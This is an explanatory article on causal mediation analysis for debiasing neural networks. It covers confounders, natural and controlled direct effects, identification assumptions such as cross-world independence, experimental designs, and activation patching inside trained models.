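# Causal inference in deep learning debiasing: mediation analysis, randomisation and their limits

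## What does causal inference offer to people who debias neural networks?

Causal inference is the study of what would happen if somebody changed something, rather than what tends to occur together. Epidemiologists, economists and computer scientists developed most of it to study patients, workers and policies. Since about 2020, machine-learning researchers have used its tools for *debiasing*, which means changing a neural network's data, training or predictions so that the network stops relying on an unwanted pattern.

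Visual question answering, in which a model answers a question about a photograph, is a well-known case. A badly biased model asked "What colour are the bananas?" answers "yellow" even when the bananas in the photograph are green. *RUBi* (Cadene, Dancette and colleagues, 2019) explains why training rewards this. Most bananas in the training photographs are yellow, so a model can score well by linking the words "what", "colour" and "bananas" to the most common answer, which is much easier than finding the banana and judging its colour. The test photographs usually have the same proportions, so the test score does not expose the shortcut. A model given only the questions still got about 44% of the answers right on VQA v2, a widely used benchmark.

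The shortcut shows up when the common answers differ between training and test, as they do by design in the VQA-CP v2 benchmark. A question-only model scored 16% there. Models that received the images lost accuracy too. In the results collected in *Counterfactual VQA* (Niu, Tang and colleagues, 2020), UpDn, a standard model, scored 63% on VQA v2 and 40% on VQA-CP v2.

Those systems are old, but newer ones make a similar mistake when they count. *CounterCount* (2026) tested 16 vision-language models, which handle both images and text, on pictures altered to show an unusual number of some attribute. Accuracy fell from 91.6% on the ordinary pictures to 49.5% on the altered ones, and most of the wrong answers gave the usual number. People still answered nearly all the questions correctly. The pictures were synthetic, so the result does not show how often the fault occurs with everyday photographs,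 and the models relied more on the image when they had room to reason or were warned that the counts might be unusual. Researchers also still use colour as a test. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studied models of 3 to 10 billion parameters with 469 recoloured images, including a blue strawberry and an orange elephant. It kept the cases in which a model named the altered colour when asked about the picture and the normal colour when asked about the world, to study how the network chooses between the two.

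A network that processes a photograph and a question turns them into long lists of numbers, called its *representation* of the input. A *learned feature* is a direction, a unit or a group of units in the representation that researchers take to stand for some property of the input, such as yellowness. The association between "bananas" and "yellow" is a *spurious correlation* because it holds in the training data but may not hold elsewhere. A *nuisance* is a property whose association with the label changes between settings, and the usual example is the background of a photograph. In *CouCE* (2026), a paper on networks that judge how similar two images are, a conventionally trained network ranked a dunlin in a matching habitat above the correct bird, a sandpiper.

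More data of the same kind will not necessarily help. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorted questions into three levels: seeing (what can I infer about a disease from a symptom?), doing (what if I take aspirin?) and imagining (did the aspirin stop my headache?). Passive observation alone cannot answer a question about doing, however large the dataset, because the same observations fit more than one causal explanation. Pearl drew sweeping conclusions from this about the learning machines of 2018, but the narrower logical point does not depend on them. It matters for debiasing because we need something beyond the correlations to decide which of them to keep.

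### Confounders, mediators and the coin flip

That something is usually a *structural causal model*, a set of variables each computed from its direct causes and some noise. Researchers tend to draw it as a graph with arrows. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2026), in *Causal Inference*, illustrate the idea with a job-training programme. Let Z be a person's education and motivation, X enrolment in the programme, and Y later employment:

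Z = f_Z(noise)

X = f_X(Z, noise)

Y = f_Y(Z, X, noise)

An *intervention*, written do(X = 1), replaces the second equation with X = 1. Everybody now enrols, whatever their motivation, and we assume that the equations for Z and Y stay the same. Wang and colleagues warn that this assumption can fail, for instance when assigning a treatment also changes how people report the outcome.

Z is a *confounder* here, a common cause of X and Y. Motivated people enrol more often and would find work more often anyway, so a plain comparison of participants with everyone else flatters the programme. If Z is measured, contains nothing that X itself causes, and blocks every route by which X and Y share a cause, the *back-door formula* removes the distortion:

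P(Y = y | do(X = x)) = Σ_z P(Y = y | X = x, Z = z) P(Z = z)

The formula averages the rate of the outcome among people with treatment x across the groups z, weighting each group by its share of the whole population. An ordinary conditional probability differs only in weighting each group by its share of the people who got x.

Some invented numbers show how much it can matter. Suppose half the population is motivated, and that 80% of the motivated enrol against 20% of the rest. With the programme, 70% of motivated people find work; without it, 60% do. For the unmotivated the figures are 40% and 30%. The programme is worth ten percentage points to everybody. But participants find work 64% of the time and non-participants 36%, so the raw gap is 28 points. Weight both groups half and half, as the formula requires, and the rates become 55% and 45%, which recovers the ten. The calculation would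 break down if no motivated person had stayed out, since there would be nothing to put in one of the cells. (Statisticians call the requirement that every such combination occur *positivity*.)

Randomising achieves the same thing without needing to know what Z is. If a coin flip decides who enrols, motivation no longer influences enrolment, so the arrow from Z to X disappears, along with the arrows into X from every other background cause, measured or not. The people who get the programme are then a simple random sample of the population. As *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) puts it, in a completely randomised experiment "association is causation".

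*CouCE* applies the same reasoning to photographs. In its graph, the background influences both the image and the spurious features that distort the similarity score. Setting the image from outside removes the arrow from background to image, but *CouCE* points out that the background still affects the score through the spurious features. Removing confounding therefore doesn't always stop a nuisance variable from influencing the output.

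People usually turn to mediators for the other job. A *mediator* is a variable through which a cause produces part of its effect. It lies downstream of the treatment, so randomising the treatment does not remove it. Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001) repeats a classic example of a birth-control pill that may cause thrombosis directly but also prevents pregnancies, which themselves raise the risk of thrombosis. The total effect of the pill varies with marital status and anything else that alters the chance of pregnancy. The direct effect is closer to a stable biological fact and carries over from one population to another. That stability appeals to someone whose model works on one set of photographs and fails on the next.

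### Six effects from one equation

Defining the direct effect precisely is harder than the example suggests. Y(x, m) is the outcome that a given person, or a given input to a network, would have if the treatment were x and the mediator m. M(x) is the value the mediator would take under treatment x. These are called *potential outcomes* because at most one combination happens at a time. Treated is 1 and untreated is 0, the *reference value* against which we measure change. The reference is fairly obvious for a drug, but somebody has to choose one for a question or a photograph.

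Now take a case in which treatment and mediator *interact*, meaning that the effect of each depends on the level of the other:

Y(x, m) = x + 2m + 3xm, with M(1) = 1 and M(0) = 0

The four outcomes are Y(0, 0) = 0, Y(1, 0) = 1, Y(0, 1) = 2 and Y(1, 1) = 6. Each of the six standard effects is the difference between two of these outcomes. In a population, each effect would be an average over individuals.

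| Effect | Definition | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect (TE) | Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)) | 6 |
| Natural direct effect (NDE) | Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0)) | 1 |
| Natural indirect effect (NIE) | Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)) | 2 |
| Total indirect effect (TIE) | TE − NDE = Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)) | 5 |
| Total direct effect (TDE) | TE − NIE = Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(1)) | 4 |
| Controlled direct effect, CDE(m) | Y(1, m) − Y(0, m), with the same m for everyone | 1 if m = 0, 4 if m = 1 |

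The natural effects need nested hypotheticals, which are easier to follow in an example about discrimination. Suppose the treatment is an applicant's sex, with male as the reference, the mediator is qualifications, and the outcome is hiring. In Pearl's reading, the NDE is the change in men's hiring if employers treated men's applications as though they came from women, while the men's qualifications stayed the same. The NIE is the change if men had women's qualifications but employers still treated them as men.

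In the table the NDE and the NIE add up to 3, half the total effect. The missing 3 comes from the term 3xm, which contributes only when treatment and mediator are both switched on. Each natural effect involves switching on only one of them, so neither includes this term. The TIE and the TDE both include it, so the total effect equals NDE + TIE (1 + 5) or NIE + TDE (2 + 4). A finer scheme by the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, set out in *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators*, keeps the interaction separate. With the mediator's fixed level at 0, it splits the total effect of 6 into a controlled direct effect of 1, a pure indirect effect of 2, a mediated interaction of 3, and a reference interaction of 0.

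The natural direct and indirect effects can both be zero even when a treatment works. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* describes a drug that activates certain proteins in the body and then attacks the disease jointly with them. The patient recovers, but the natural direct effect is zero because the drug does nothing without the proteins, and the natural indirect effect is zero because the proteins do nothing without the drug.

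The controlled direct effect (CDE) has a different problem, which is that it can depend on where we fix the mediator. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when on the drug, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. If we hold aspirin at this patient's untreated level, which is none, the drug has no direct effect. If we give everyone aspirin, it has one. We also can't subtract a CDE from the total effect and call the remainder indirect. In our example, the remainder is 5 or 2, depending on where we fix m. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* states more generally that the remainder loses its causal meaning when exposure and mediator interact.

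Without the term 3xm, every direct effect in our example would be 1, every indirect effect 2, and the total 3. Researchers who worked with linear models could therefore speak of "the direct effect" without ambiguity. Neural networks are not linear, so the phrase can refer to several quantities. In our example with the term included, removing the direct effect leaves 5 if we subtract the NDE and 2 if we subtract the TDE. How much this matters in a real network is an empirical question. When Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) measured gender bias in the language model GPT-2 in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, they were surprised to find that the direct and indirect effects added up to roughly the total.

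### From epidemiology to vision and language

The ideas are much older than deep learning. Sewall Wright was drawing path diagrams in 1921, and Jerzy Neyman introduced potential outcomes for randomised experiments in 1923. Social scientists later developed direct effects within linear equations, where the distinctions above do not arise. In 1986, James Robins considered what we now call the controlled direct effect when he asked whether a first treatment would still matter if everybody received a second one.

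Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, defined the "pure" direct effect and the total indirect effect. They also showed that adjusting for the intermediate variable, the most common way of estimating a direct effect, can give a biased answer, and that randomising the exposure does not separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions. In 2001, Pearl adopted their definition of the pure direct effect, renamed the effect "natural", and connected it to causal graphs. Both terms are still used. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators*, for example, calls the NDE the "pure natural direct effect" and the TDE the "total natural direct effect".

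Pearl's paper also gave the effects a new use. He imagined a drug company that wants to eliminate a headache its product causes, and needs to know whether the drug would still work once patients stopped taking aspirin for that headache. Fixing everyone's aspirin intake at one level does not answer this, since people take aspirin for other reasons too. The company wants to switch off the path from drug to headache and leave the other paths active. Most requests to debias a network are similarly requests to switch off one path. In visual question answering, the aim is to switch off the path that leads from the question straight to "yellow", while still letting the model use the question.

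*Unbiased Scene Graph Generation from Biased Training* (Tang, Niu and colleagues, 2020) applied mediation analysis, which computer vision had neglected for years, to the task of listing the relationships between objects in a picture. Some relationship labels are far more common than others in the training data, so models predicted "on" instead of "walk on", "sit on" or "lay on". The same skewed statistics also help models rule out nonsense such as an apple wearing a hat. Guessing relationships from the classes of the objects alone recovered 30.1% of the true ones within the top 100 guesses, at most 1.5 points behind the best systems of the time. The usual remedies, resampling and reweighting the training data, make no allowance for the useful part of the bias, and Tang and colleagues found that they generalised poorly to relationships the model had not seen.

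Researchers who borrowed from causal inference mainly hoped to remove a harmful influence while keeping the useful context. Niu and colleagues applied this distinction to models that answer questions about images. Such a model should use the words "what colour" to narrow the answer to colours, but it should not answer "yellow" just because the question mentions bananas. They proposed to remove this second influence by subtracting one causal effect from another. Vig and colleagues instead wanted to find where bias travels in a language model, and they treated single neurons and attention heads (the components that move information between words) as mediators.

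Measuring a natural direct effect on a person would require observing the same person both treated and untreated, which is impossible. Vig and colleagues noted that networks do not have this limitation, because an experimenter can run the same sentence through a network under any intervention they can devise. This is an advantage for studying the network's own computation, but identifying which causes in the world produced the correlations in the training data still requires the usual assumptions.

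Debiasing papers borrow different effects from mediation analysis. Tang and colleagues score relationships by the TDE. Niu and colleagues treat the direct path from question to answer as the bias, so they discard the NDE and keep the TIE. *Beyond Spurious Signals* (2025), on large models that combine text and images, places the bias in the mediator and therefore keeps the NDE, which Niu and colleagues discard. Both choices are coherent because the two graphs put the unwanted influence in different places, but a reader who sees only "we use the direct effect" could easily confuse them. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) tries to shrink the TE and also reports the NDE and NIE. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) uses the CDE for models that score a language model's answers,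 holding the suspect neurons at their median values. It also tried zeros and the NDE, but chose medians for a practical rather than causal reason, because they did best on the benchmarks.

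## When can direct and indirect effects be identified?

To compute the NDE of the job-training programme, we need Y(1, M(0)), which is whether a person would find work after the programme if their mediator had the value it would have had without the programme. Since we can't observe the same person both treated and untreated, no dataset contains this outcome. We can *identify* a causal quantity when the evidence and our stated assumptions leave only one possible value for it. For natural effects, we have to rely heavily on the assumptions.

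### Seven conditions

Suppose the mediator M is a certificate that participants often earn but others can also earn on their own. Z is everything we measured about people before the programme began, and ⊥ means "is statistically independent of". The table lists the usual conditions and one way the training example could break each.

| Condition | Formal statement | How the example could break it |
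|---|---|---|
| Consistency | If X = x, then M = M(x); if also M = m, then Y = Y(x, m) | "The programme" is really several courses of different quality |
| Positivity | At every z, each x has a chance above zero, and so does each m under each x | In some group, every participant earns the certificate |
| No treatment–outcome confounding | Y(x, m) ⊥ X given Z | Motivation, which we failed to measure, raises both enrolment and employment |
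| No treatment–mediator confounding | M(x) ⊥ X given Z | Unmeasured motivation raises both enrolment and the chance of a certificate |
| No mediator–outcome confounding | Y(x, m) ⊥ M given X and Z | Among participants, unmeasured talent helps people to earn the certificate and to find work |
| No mediator–outcome confounder that the treatment affects | The graph contains no such variable | The programme raises confidence, which helps in both the exam and the job interview |
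| Cross-world independence | Y(x, m) ⊥ M(x′) given Z, where x and x′ differ | A hidden trait affects the certificate only without the programme, and employment only with it |

Consistency sounds trivial, but it fails when one label covers several treatments. Wang and colleagues mention the effect of obesity on heart disease. A person can get below the threshold for obesity by dieting, exercising or falling ill, and the heart may respond differently to each. For a mediator, consistency also means that the outcome depends on the certificate itself and not on how the person came by it. (Learned features raise the same worry.)

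Measuring a confounder usually deals with it, but not when the treatment affects the confounder. If the programme raises confidence, then Y(1, M(0)) describes a person who has their trained level of confidence at the job interview and their untrained level in the exam. To work out how often such a person finds work, we would need to know how the two levels are related within the same person, and we only ever see one of them. This kind of variable is called a *recanting witness*. Miles (2022), in *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects*, notes that even a well-controlled randomised experiment cannot rule it out. Stronger assumptions can make the calculation possible. Andrews and Didelez (2020), in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, show that it works if every relationship is linear, because the programme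 then adds the same amount to everybody's confidence.

### Sequential ignorability and the mediation formula

Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, packed the independence conditions into two lines, a version of what statisticians call *sequential ignorability*:

{Y(x′, m), M(x)} ⊥ X given Z

Y(x′, m) ⊥ M(x) given X = x and Z

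Both lines must hold for all values of x, x′ and m, and positivity must hold too. The first line means that enrolment is as good as random among people with the same measured background. The second means that the mediator is as good as random among people with the same background and treatment. Z may contain only variables from before the treatment, so confidence can't be one of them. The second line also includes an assumption that is easy to miss, cross-world independence, because x′ may differ from x.

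If these conditions hold, Pearl's *mediation formula* gives the missing average:

E[Y(x, M(x′))] = Σ_z Σ_m E[Y | X = x, M = m, Z = z] P(M = m | X = x′, Z = z) P(Z = z)

When there is no Z to adjust for, the two natural effects become

NDE = Σ_m (E[Y | X = 1, M = m] − E[Y | X = 0, M = m]) P(M = m | X = 0)

NIE = Σ_m E[Y | X = 0, M = m] (P(M = m | X = 1) − P(M = m | X = 0))

For the NDE, we compare the employment rates of participants and non-participants with the same certificate status, then average the differences using the non-participants' certificate rate. For the NIE, we keep the non-participants' employment rates with and without a certificate fixed, and calculate how much their overall employment rate would change if certificates were as common as among participants.

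The proof in Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020), *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, is short and shows where each condition comes in. We start by sorting people according to M(0):

E[Y(1, M(0))] = Σ_m E[Y(1, m) | M(0) = m] P(M(0) = m)

This follows from ordinary probability. Under cross-world independence, we can then drop "M(0) = m" from the first factor. Under the remaining conditions, we can replace E[Y(1, m)] with the average outcome among treated people who have M = m, and P(M(0) = m) with the proportion of untreated people who have M = m.

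### Why randomising the treatment is not enough

Let X, U and V be three fair coin tosses, of which we see only X. The mediator M is 1 if U = 1 or if X and V are both 1, and 0 otherwise. The outcome is Y = U. Neither X nor M affects Y, so every direct and indirect effect of X on Y is zero.

Now look at the data. Among untreated people, M equals U, so half of them have M = 1. Their average outcome is 1 when M = 1 and 0 when M = 0. Among treated people, three quarters have M = 1. Only two thirds of that group have U = 1, so its average outcome is 2/3, while treated people with M = 0 still average 0. The mediation formula gives

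NDE = (0 − 0) × 1/2 + (2/3 − 1) × 1/2 = −1/6

NIE = 0 × (1/4 − 1/2) + 1 × (3/4 − 1/2) = 1/4

Both answers are wrong, and a larger sample would only make us more confident in them. The hidden toss U confounds the mediator and the outcome. Treatment moves some people with U = 0 into the group with M = 1, which lowers that group's average outcome even though nobody's outcome has changed. Randomising treatment made the treated and untreated groups comparable overall, but not within each level of M.

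Checking that the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect doesn't expose the mistake either. The average outcome is 1/2 in both groups, so the experiment correctly shows a total effect of zero. The same formula gives a total indirect effect of 1/6, which cancels the false direct effect of −1/6.

If we measured U, we could estimate the NDE correctly by comparing people with the same U, which gives zero. We still couldn't estimate the NIE, because its formula requires the average outcome of untreated people with U = 0 and M = 1. There are no such people, so positivity fails.

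### An assumption that ordinary experiments cannot test

Suppose we can randomise the mediator as well. That removes the problem with U, but it still doesn't identify the natural effects.

Suppose that in two populations, A and B, untreated people always have an outcome of 0, and M(0) and M(1) are independent fair coin tosses. Each person also has a number L, either 0 or 1. If we treat them, their outcome is 1 when M equals L and 0 otherwise. L equals M(0) in population A and 1 − M(0) in population B.

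If we randomise only the treatment, populations A and B give the same data: at each value of M, half of the treated people have an outcome of 1, and none of the untreated do. The two populations also give the same data as each other if we randomise the mediator as well. Yet Y(1, M(0)) is always 1 in A and always 0 in B, so the NDE is 1 in A and 0 in B. The mediation formula wrongly gives 1/2 for both, even though cross-world independence is the only condition that fails.

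Andrews and Didelez describe a more realistic case, in which knee surgery may improve quality of life by increasing walking speed. They imagine a gene that damages knee joints and also worsens surgical scars. Without surgery, the gene slows people down. Surgery prevents this by replacing the joint, but the gene then lowers quality of life through scarring. The gene therefore links walking speed without surgery to quality of life with surgery. It does not confound walking speed and quality of life among patients who had surgery or among those who did not, so the usual search for confounders would miss it. Andrews and Didelez add that many analysts equate cross-world independence with the absence of a confounder that the treatment affects. These conditions are roughly equivalent only if we also assume that all the noise terms in the structural causal model are independent.

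Testing the condition directly would require observing M(0) and Y(1, m) in the same individual. We would have to withhold the treatment, restore the person to exactly their original state, and then treat them. This is rarely possible with people, though a neural network can be reset at will. Assigning the mediator ourselves doesn't help because, as Miles notes, we then no longer see the mediator value that the treatment would have produced. The 2023 textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* states that no physical experiment can ensure cross-world independence.

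Critics hold that there is "no causation without manipulation". Since no manipulation of X and M produces Y(1, M(0)), they conclude that natural effects are not well-founded scientific quantities. They also object that the assumption is easy to make without noticing. In Pearl's models it follows from independent noise terms, which many statisticians regard as a mild requirement. Wang and colleagues found that, in a model with only three yes-or-no variables, this requirement imposes 104 constraints beyond those needed for the average effect of the treatment. Most of these are cross-world claims that we cannot test even if we randomise the treatment.

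Pearl saw cross-world independence as a link between experiments. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) explains that if one experiment gives us the distribution of M(0) and another gives us that of Y(1, m), this assumption is what allows us to combine them. Pearl also argued that people can judge such independences properly only when they think about the mechanisms that generate each variable. Natural effects do match questions that people ask. In 1996, a US appeals court described something close to a natural direct effect when it held that the central question in a discrimination case is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race, age or sex and everything else had been the same.

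Andrews and Didelez accept the critics' logic but still consider natural effects useful. They simulated the knee example over a range of plausible settings. When the outcome was a yes-or-no variable, the mediation formula missed the true NDE by at most 0.04, but the relative error was almost 70%. They recommend arguing for the assumption case by case, using what is known about the mechanism. This seems right to me for medicine, where the mechanism is often partly known, but it is little help to anyone who cannot say what the hidden traits might be.

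Nabi and Benkeser (2026), in *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures*, looked for cases in which the problem disappears. In one example, a programme chlorinates drinking water, and the mediator is contamination at the household tap. Suppose that, without chlorine, a household's water is contaminated exactly when there is a source of contamination upstream. M(0) can then be inferred from whether there is an upstream source, even for households that received chlorine, and Y(1, M(0)) becomes an ordinary quantity. Nabi and Benkeser do not claim that such markers exist in most settings.

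### Effects that avoid the cross-world assumption

Controlled direct effects (CDEs) are the simplest alternative, since they only require us to set the treatment and the mediator. In populations A and B, the CDE is 1/2 at either value of M, and an experiment would confirm it. Subtracting the CDE from the total effect gives the part of the effect that would vanish if we fixed everyone's mediator at the chosen value, but this difference is not an indirect effect.

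*Randomised interventional effects* stay closer to the natural ones. We give each person a mediator value drawn at random from the M(0) values of people with the same background, instead of their own M(0). This breaks any link between a person's mediator and their other traits, so we don't need cross-world independence. We can also allow for confounders that the treatment affects, provided we measure them. When there are no such confounders, the mediation formula still applies, but it gives the interventional effects instead of the natural ones. The answer of 1/2 for populations A and B is correct for the interventional direct effect, although it was wrong for the NDE.

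However, Miles proved that an interventional indirect effect can appear even when no individual has an indirect effect. For example, suppose a fair coin toss sets each person's mediator to 0 or 1 under treatment, and half the people are responders, whose outcome equals their mediator. Everyone else's outcome is always 0. Without treatment, responders keep the same mediator value and everyone else's is 0. Nobody has an indirect effect, because the treatment changes the mediator only in people whose outcome doesn't depend on it. But random draws can give responders other people's mediator values. The chance of drawing a 1 is 1/2 from the treated values and 1/4 from the untreated ones, so the interventional indirect effect is 1/2 × (1/2 − 1/4) = 1/8. Interventional direct and indirect effects also may not add up to the ordinary total effect. They suit questions about policies that would change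 how common a mediator is, although Nabi and Benkeser doubt that doctors would often assign mediators at random.

*Separable effects* split the treatment into two components rather than intervening on the mediator. One component affects the outcome only through the mediator, and the other only outside it. For example, a vaccine might have one ingredient that produces immunity and another that causes side effects. If a future trial gave people only the component that bypasses the mediator, M would stay at M(0) and we would observe the outcome directly. In our example, such a trial would distinguish population A from population B. Robins and colleagues value this approach because it turns a mediation question into one that an experiment can answer. Predicting the trial's result from existing data still requires assumptions, but *Bounds for causal mediation effects* (2025) notes that none of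 them are cross-world.

The difficulty is finding a believable way to split the treatment. Such a split is much easier to imagine for a vaccine than for a person's sex. *On relation between separable indirect effect, natural indirect effect, and interventional indirect* (2025) also argues that separable effects no longer measure mediation when the treatment affects a confounder of the mediator and the outcome.

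### Bounds and sensitivity analysis

Researchers who want to keep natural effects as their target can instead report how much the result depends on the assumptions. Without cross-world independence, the data limit the NDE to a range when the treatment, mediator and outcome are all binary. For populations A and B, that range is 0 to 1, with one population's NDE at each end. In one of the simulations by Andrews and Didelez, the true NDE was −0.055 and the mediation formula gave −0.017, but the bounds ran from −0.424 to 0.566, so they did not determine the sign of the effect.

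Imai and colleagues developed a sensitivity analysis for hidden confounders of the mediator and the outcome. They fit one linear equation for each variable and let ρ be the correlation between the equations' error terms. ρ is zero under sequential ignorability. The analyst tries other values to see how the indirect effect changes.

They applied the method to an experiment in which 136 students watched a news story that presented a Ku Klux Klan rally as either a matter of free speech or a threat to public order. Students who saw the public-order version were less tolerant of the Klan, and the analysis examined whether this was because they had come to care more about public order. The estimated indirect effect was −0.51 (95% confidence interval −0.97 to −0.05). It would lose statistical significance at a ρ of about −0.49 and change sign only if ρ were below −0.68. A negative ρ would require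 an unmeasured trait that increases concern for order but reduces tolerance of the Klan, or the reverse. Conservatism, the most obvious candidate, probably increases both.

That makes the finding fairly robust, but only against confounders that existed before the students watched the news. The method does not cover confounders that the treatment affects. In 2020, Andrews and Didelez knew of no sensitivity analysis for cross-world confounders like the knee gene.

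### Experiments that manipulate the mediator

Better experiments can replace some of these assumptions. Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto (2013) show in *Experimental Designs for Identifying Causal Mechanisms* that randomising the treatment alone can never tell us the sign of the indirect effect when the mediator and outcome are binary, because the range of possible effects always includes zero.

A common remedy is to run one experiment on whether the treatment changes the mediator and another on whether the mediator changes the outcome, but this can also mislead. Suppose the treatment raises the mediator by one point in 60% of people, and in those people a one-point rise in the mediator lowers the outcome by one point. In everyone else, the treatment does not change the mediator, but a one-point rise in the mediator would raise the outcome by two points. The average effect is positive in both experiments,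 but the average indirect effect of the treatment is −0.6 points.

In the *parallel design*, researchers split the sample at random. In one half they randomise only the treatment, and in the other half they randomise both the treatment and the mediator. The first half gives the total effect and the second gives the controlled direct effects. Subtracting the average direct effect from the total effect gives the indirect effect, under two assumptions:

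- A given mediator value must lead to the same outcome whether it arose naturally or the experimenter imposed it. Without this form of consistency, the second half of the experiment tells us nothing about the natural mechanism.
- The treatment and the mediator must not interact in any individual. It is not enough for the interaction to average out.

Populations A and B show why a lack of interaction on average is not enough to identify the indirect effect. In both, the mediator has an average effect of zero with or without treatment, so the data show no interaction. But under treatment, each person's outcome depends entirely on their mediator. The parallel design would give an indirect effect of zero, although the total indirect effect is −1/2 in A and 1/2 in B.

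Imai and colleagues discuss a possible application in neuroscience. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide money, and if the other player rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Researchers used magnetic pulses to alter activity in a brain region that may link unfair offers to rejection. Every participant wore the same apparatus and none knew whether it was active, which makes consistency more plausible. But the pulses had a smaller effect on responses to fair offers than to unfair ones, so the no-interaction assumption looks false.

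The *crossover design* measures Y(1, M(0)) more directly. Researchers give each participant one treatment condition, chosen at random, and record the mediator and the outcome. They then switch the participant to the other condition while holding the mediator at its recorded value. For someone who starts untreated, they therefore observe Y(0, M(0)) and then Y(1, M(0)). This would distinguish populations A and B without any assumption about interaction. However, the design requires that imposing the mediator has no effect of its own and that nothing carries over from the first period to the second, at least on average.

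Imai and colleagues suggest using the design to study hiring. In a 2004 experiment, researchers sent employers invented CVs with typically White or typically Black names, and the CVs with White names received more replies. This experiment measured a controlled direct effect, because the researchers chose the qualifications. Researchers could get closer to a natural direct effect by collecting real CVs from Black applicants and sending them out both unchanged and with White-sounding names. Sending the two versions to different, randomly chosen employers would prevent carry-over.

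Many mediators, such as anxiety, are hard to set to an exact value. For these, Imai and colleagues propose *encouragement designs*, in which researchers only nudge the mediator, for instance by asking people to write about a frightening experience. A gentle nudge makes the consistency assumption more plausible, but the results apply only to people who respond to it.

### Inferring the hidden confounders with a neural network

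Deep learning is used in mediation analysis in two different ways. In one, *DeepMed* (Xu, Liu and Liu, 2022) uses neural networks to estimate the separate parts of the mediation formula, such as the average outcome for each treatment, mediator value and background. This helps when the relationships are complicated, but the method still explicitly assumes every condition in the table except the absence of treatment-affected confounders. It assumes that one implicitly, because cross-world independence does not hold when such a confounder exists.

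Other methods try to reconstruct unmeasured confounders. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangled Representation for Causal Mediation Analysis*, illustrate the problem with university admissions, where an applicant's economic status may affect both their choice of subject and their chance of acceptance. The data don't include economic status, but addresses and information about parents may serve as *proxies* for it. Researchers can look for a hidden variable that explains the proxies by training a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses data into a few hidden variables and reconstructs the data from them.

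An earlier method of this kind, CMAVAE, assumed that each hidden confounder affects all three of the treatment, the mediator and the outcome. The 2023 method, DMAVAE, learns a separate representation of the confounders for each pair of these variables. It replaces sequential ignorability with Pearl's weaker assumption of *piecemeal deconfounding*, which allows different variables to remove the confounding from different relationships. On simulated data, where the true effects are known, DMAVAE was more accurate than the earlier methods.

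In exchange, DMAVAE assumes that the hidden confounders fall into these three types, that the proxies capture all of them, and that the network can recover the joint distribution of hidden and observed variables from the observed ones alone. The last assumption is especially demanding because different hidden variables can produce the same observed data, so a network can reconstruct every proxy accurately and still infer the wrong confounder. The treatment must also not affect the confounders of the mediator and the outcome, so the method would not help with the confidence that people gain from the training programme.

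## How is mediation analysis done inside a neural network?

Natural effects are much easier to measure in a trained network than in people, because we can rerun the network at will. But papers on debiasing use at least three kinds of causal graph, and an effect that is easy to measure in one kind may not exist in another.

### Three causal graphs

A *world graph* shows how the data came about. *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* (Reddy, Bachu and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of predicting people's income from their socioeconomic status, education and job. Status affects education and job, education affects job, and all three affect income. Status therefore affects income partly through education and job.

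A *computation graph* shows how a network turns its inputs into an output. An ordinary feed-forward network receives status, education and job as separate numbers and passes them forward through its layers. No arrow connects one input to another, so changing the number for status leaves the numbers for education and job unchanged. The network's many mediators are all in its hidden layers, so it does not contain the mediation through education that happens in the world.

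Suppose a network predicts income as 2 × status + 3 × education, and that in the world each extra point of status raises education by one point. If we add a point to the status entry and rerun the network, the prediction rises by 2. If a real person's status rose by a point, their education would rise too, and their predicted income would rise by 5. If the network instead predicted income as 3 × education, an auditor who varied one field at a time would find no effect of status, even though a one-point rise in a real person's status would still raise their predicted income by 3.

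Reddy and colleagues address this by adding trainable connections between the inputs, following a world graph that the researcher must supply. In one simulation, a variable influenced the outcome only through other inputs. The error in its estimated total effect was 0.04 with the extra connections and 0.08 without them. The method also assumes that there are no unmeasured confounders. For a dataset on the fuel consumption of cars, Reddy and colleagues did not know the true graph, so they drew one from general knowledge and checked its arrows with GPT-3.5. The effects treated as true in that test therefore depend on the accuracy of the graph they drew.

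Researchers draw a *design graph* over the branches of a network they have built. In the graph that Niu and colleagues use for visual question answering, the arrow from question to answer corresponds to a branch that receives only the question. The arrow is there because someone built that branch, so it may not match how the rest of the network uses the question or how the annotators' answers came to depend on it.

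### Rerunning the same input

Mediation analysis is best justified when applied to a neural network's computation graph. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) observe in *The Hydra Effect* that the difficulties there are almost the opposite of the usual ones. We know the full causal model, including every parameter, and can read every variable and intervene as often as we like, but most of the variables have no obvious meaning. The researchers add that treating a network as a causal model does not imply that it has learned a causal model of its training data.

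The basic technique is *activation patching*, also called causal tracing:

1. Run the network on the original input and record the output.
2. Run it on an altered input and record the state of the component under study.
3. Run the original input again, overwrite the component with the state from step 2, and let everything after it recompute.

The third run gives Y(0, M(1)), so its difference from the first run is the natural indirect effect. To find the natural direct effect, we run the altered input while holding the component at its original state, which gives Y(1, M(0)). This procedure resembles a crossover experiment in which nothing carries over between periods.

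Most of the conditions that cause trouble in human studies are either satisfied or unnecessary inside a network. The experimenter chooses the input, so no hidden trait determines which inputs get the treatment. Cross-world independence is unnecessary because we observe Y(1, M(0)) instead of inferring it. Networks contain many confounders that the treatment affects, such as early-layer neurons that influence both the component under study and the output. These would invalidate the mediation formula, but patching does not use it. Consistency also holds in a narrow sense, because overwriting a component with the state it already had changes nothing.

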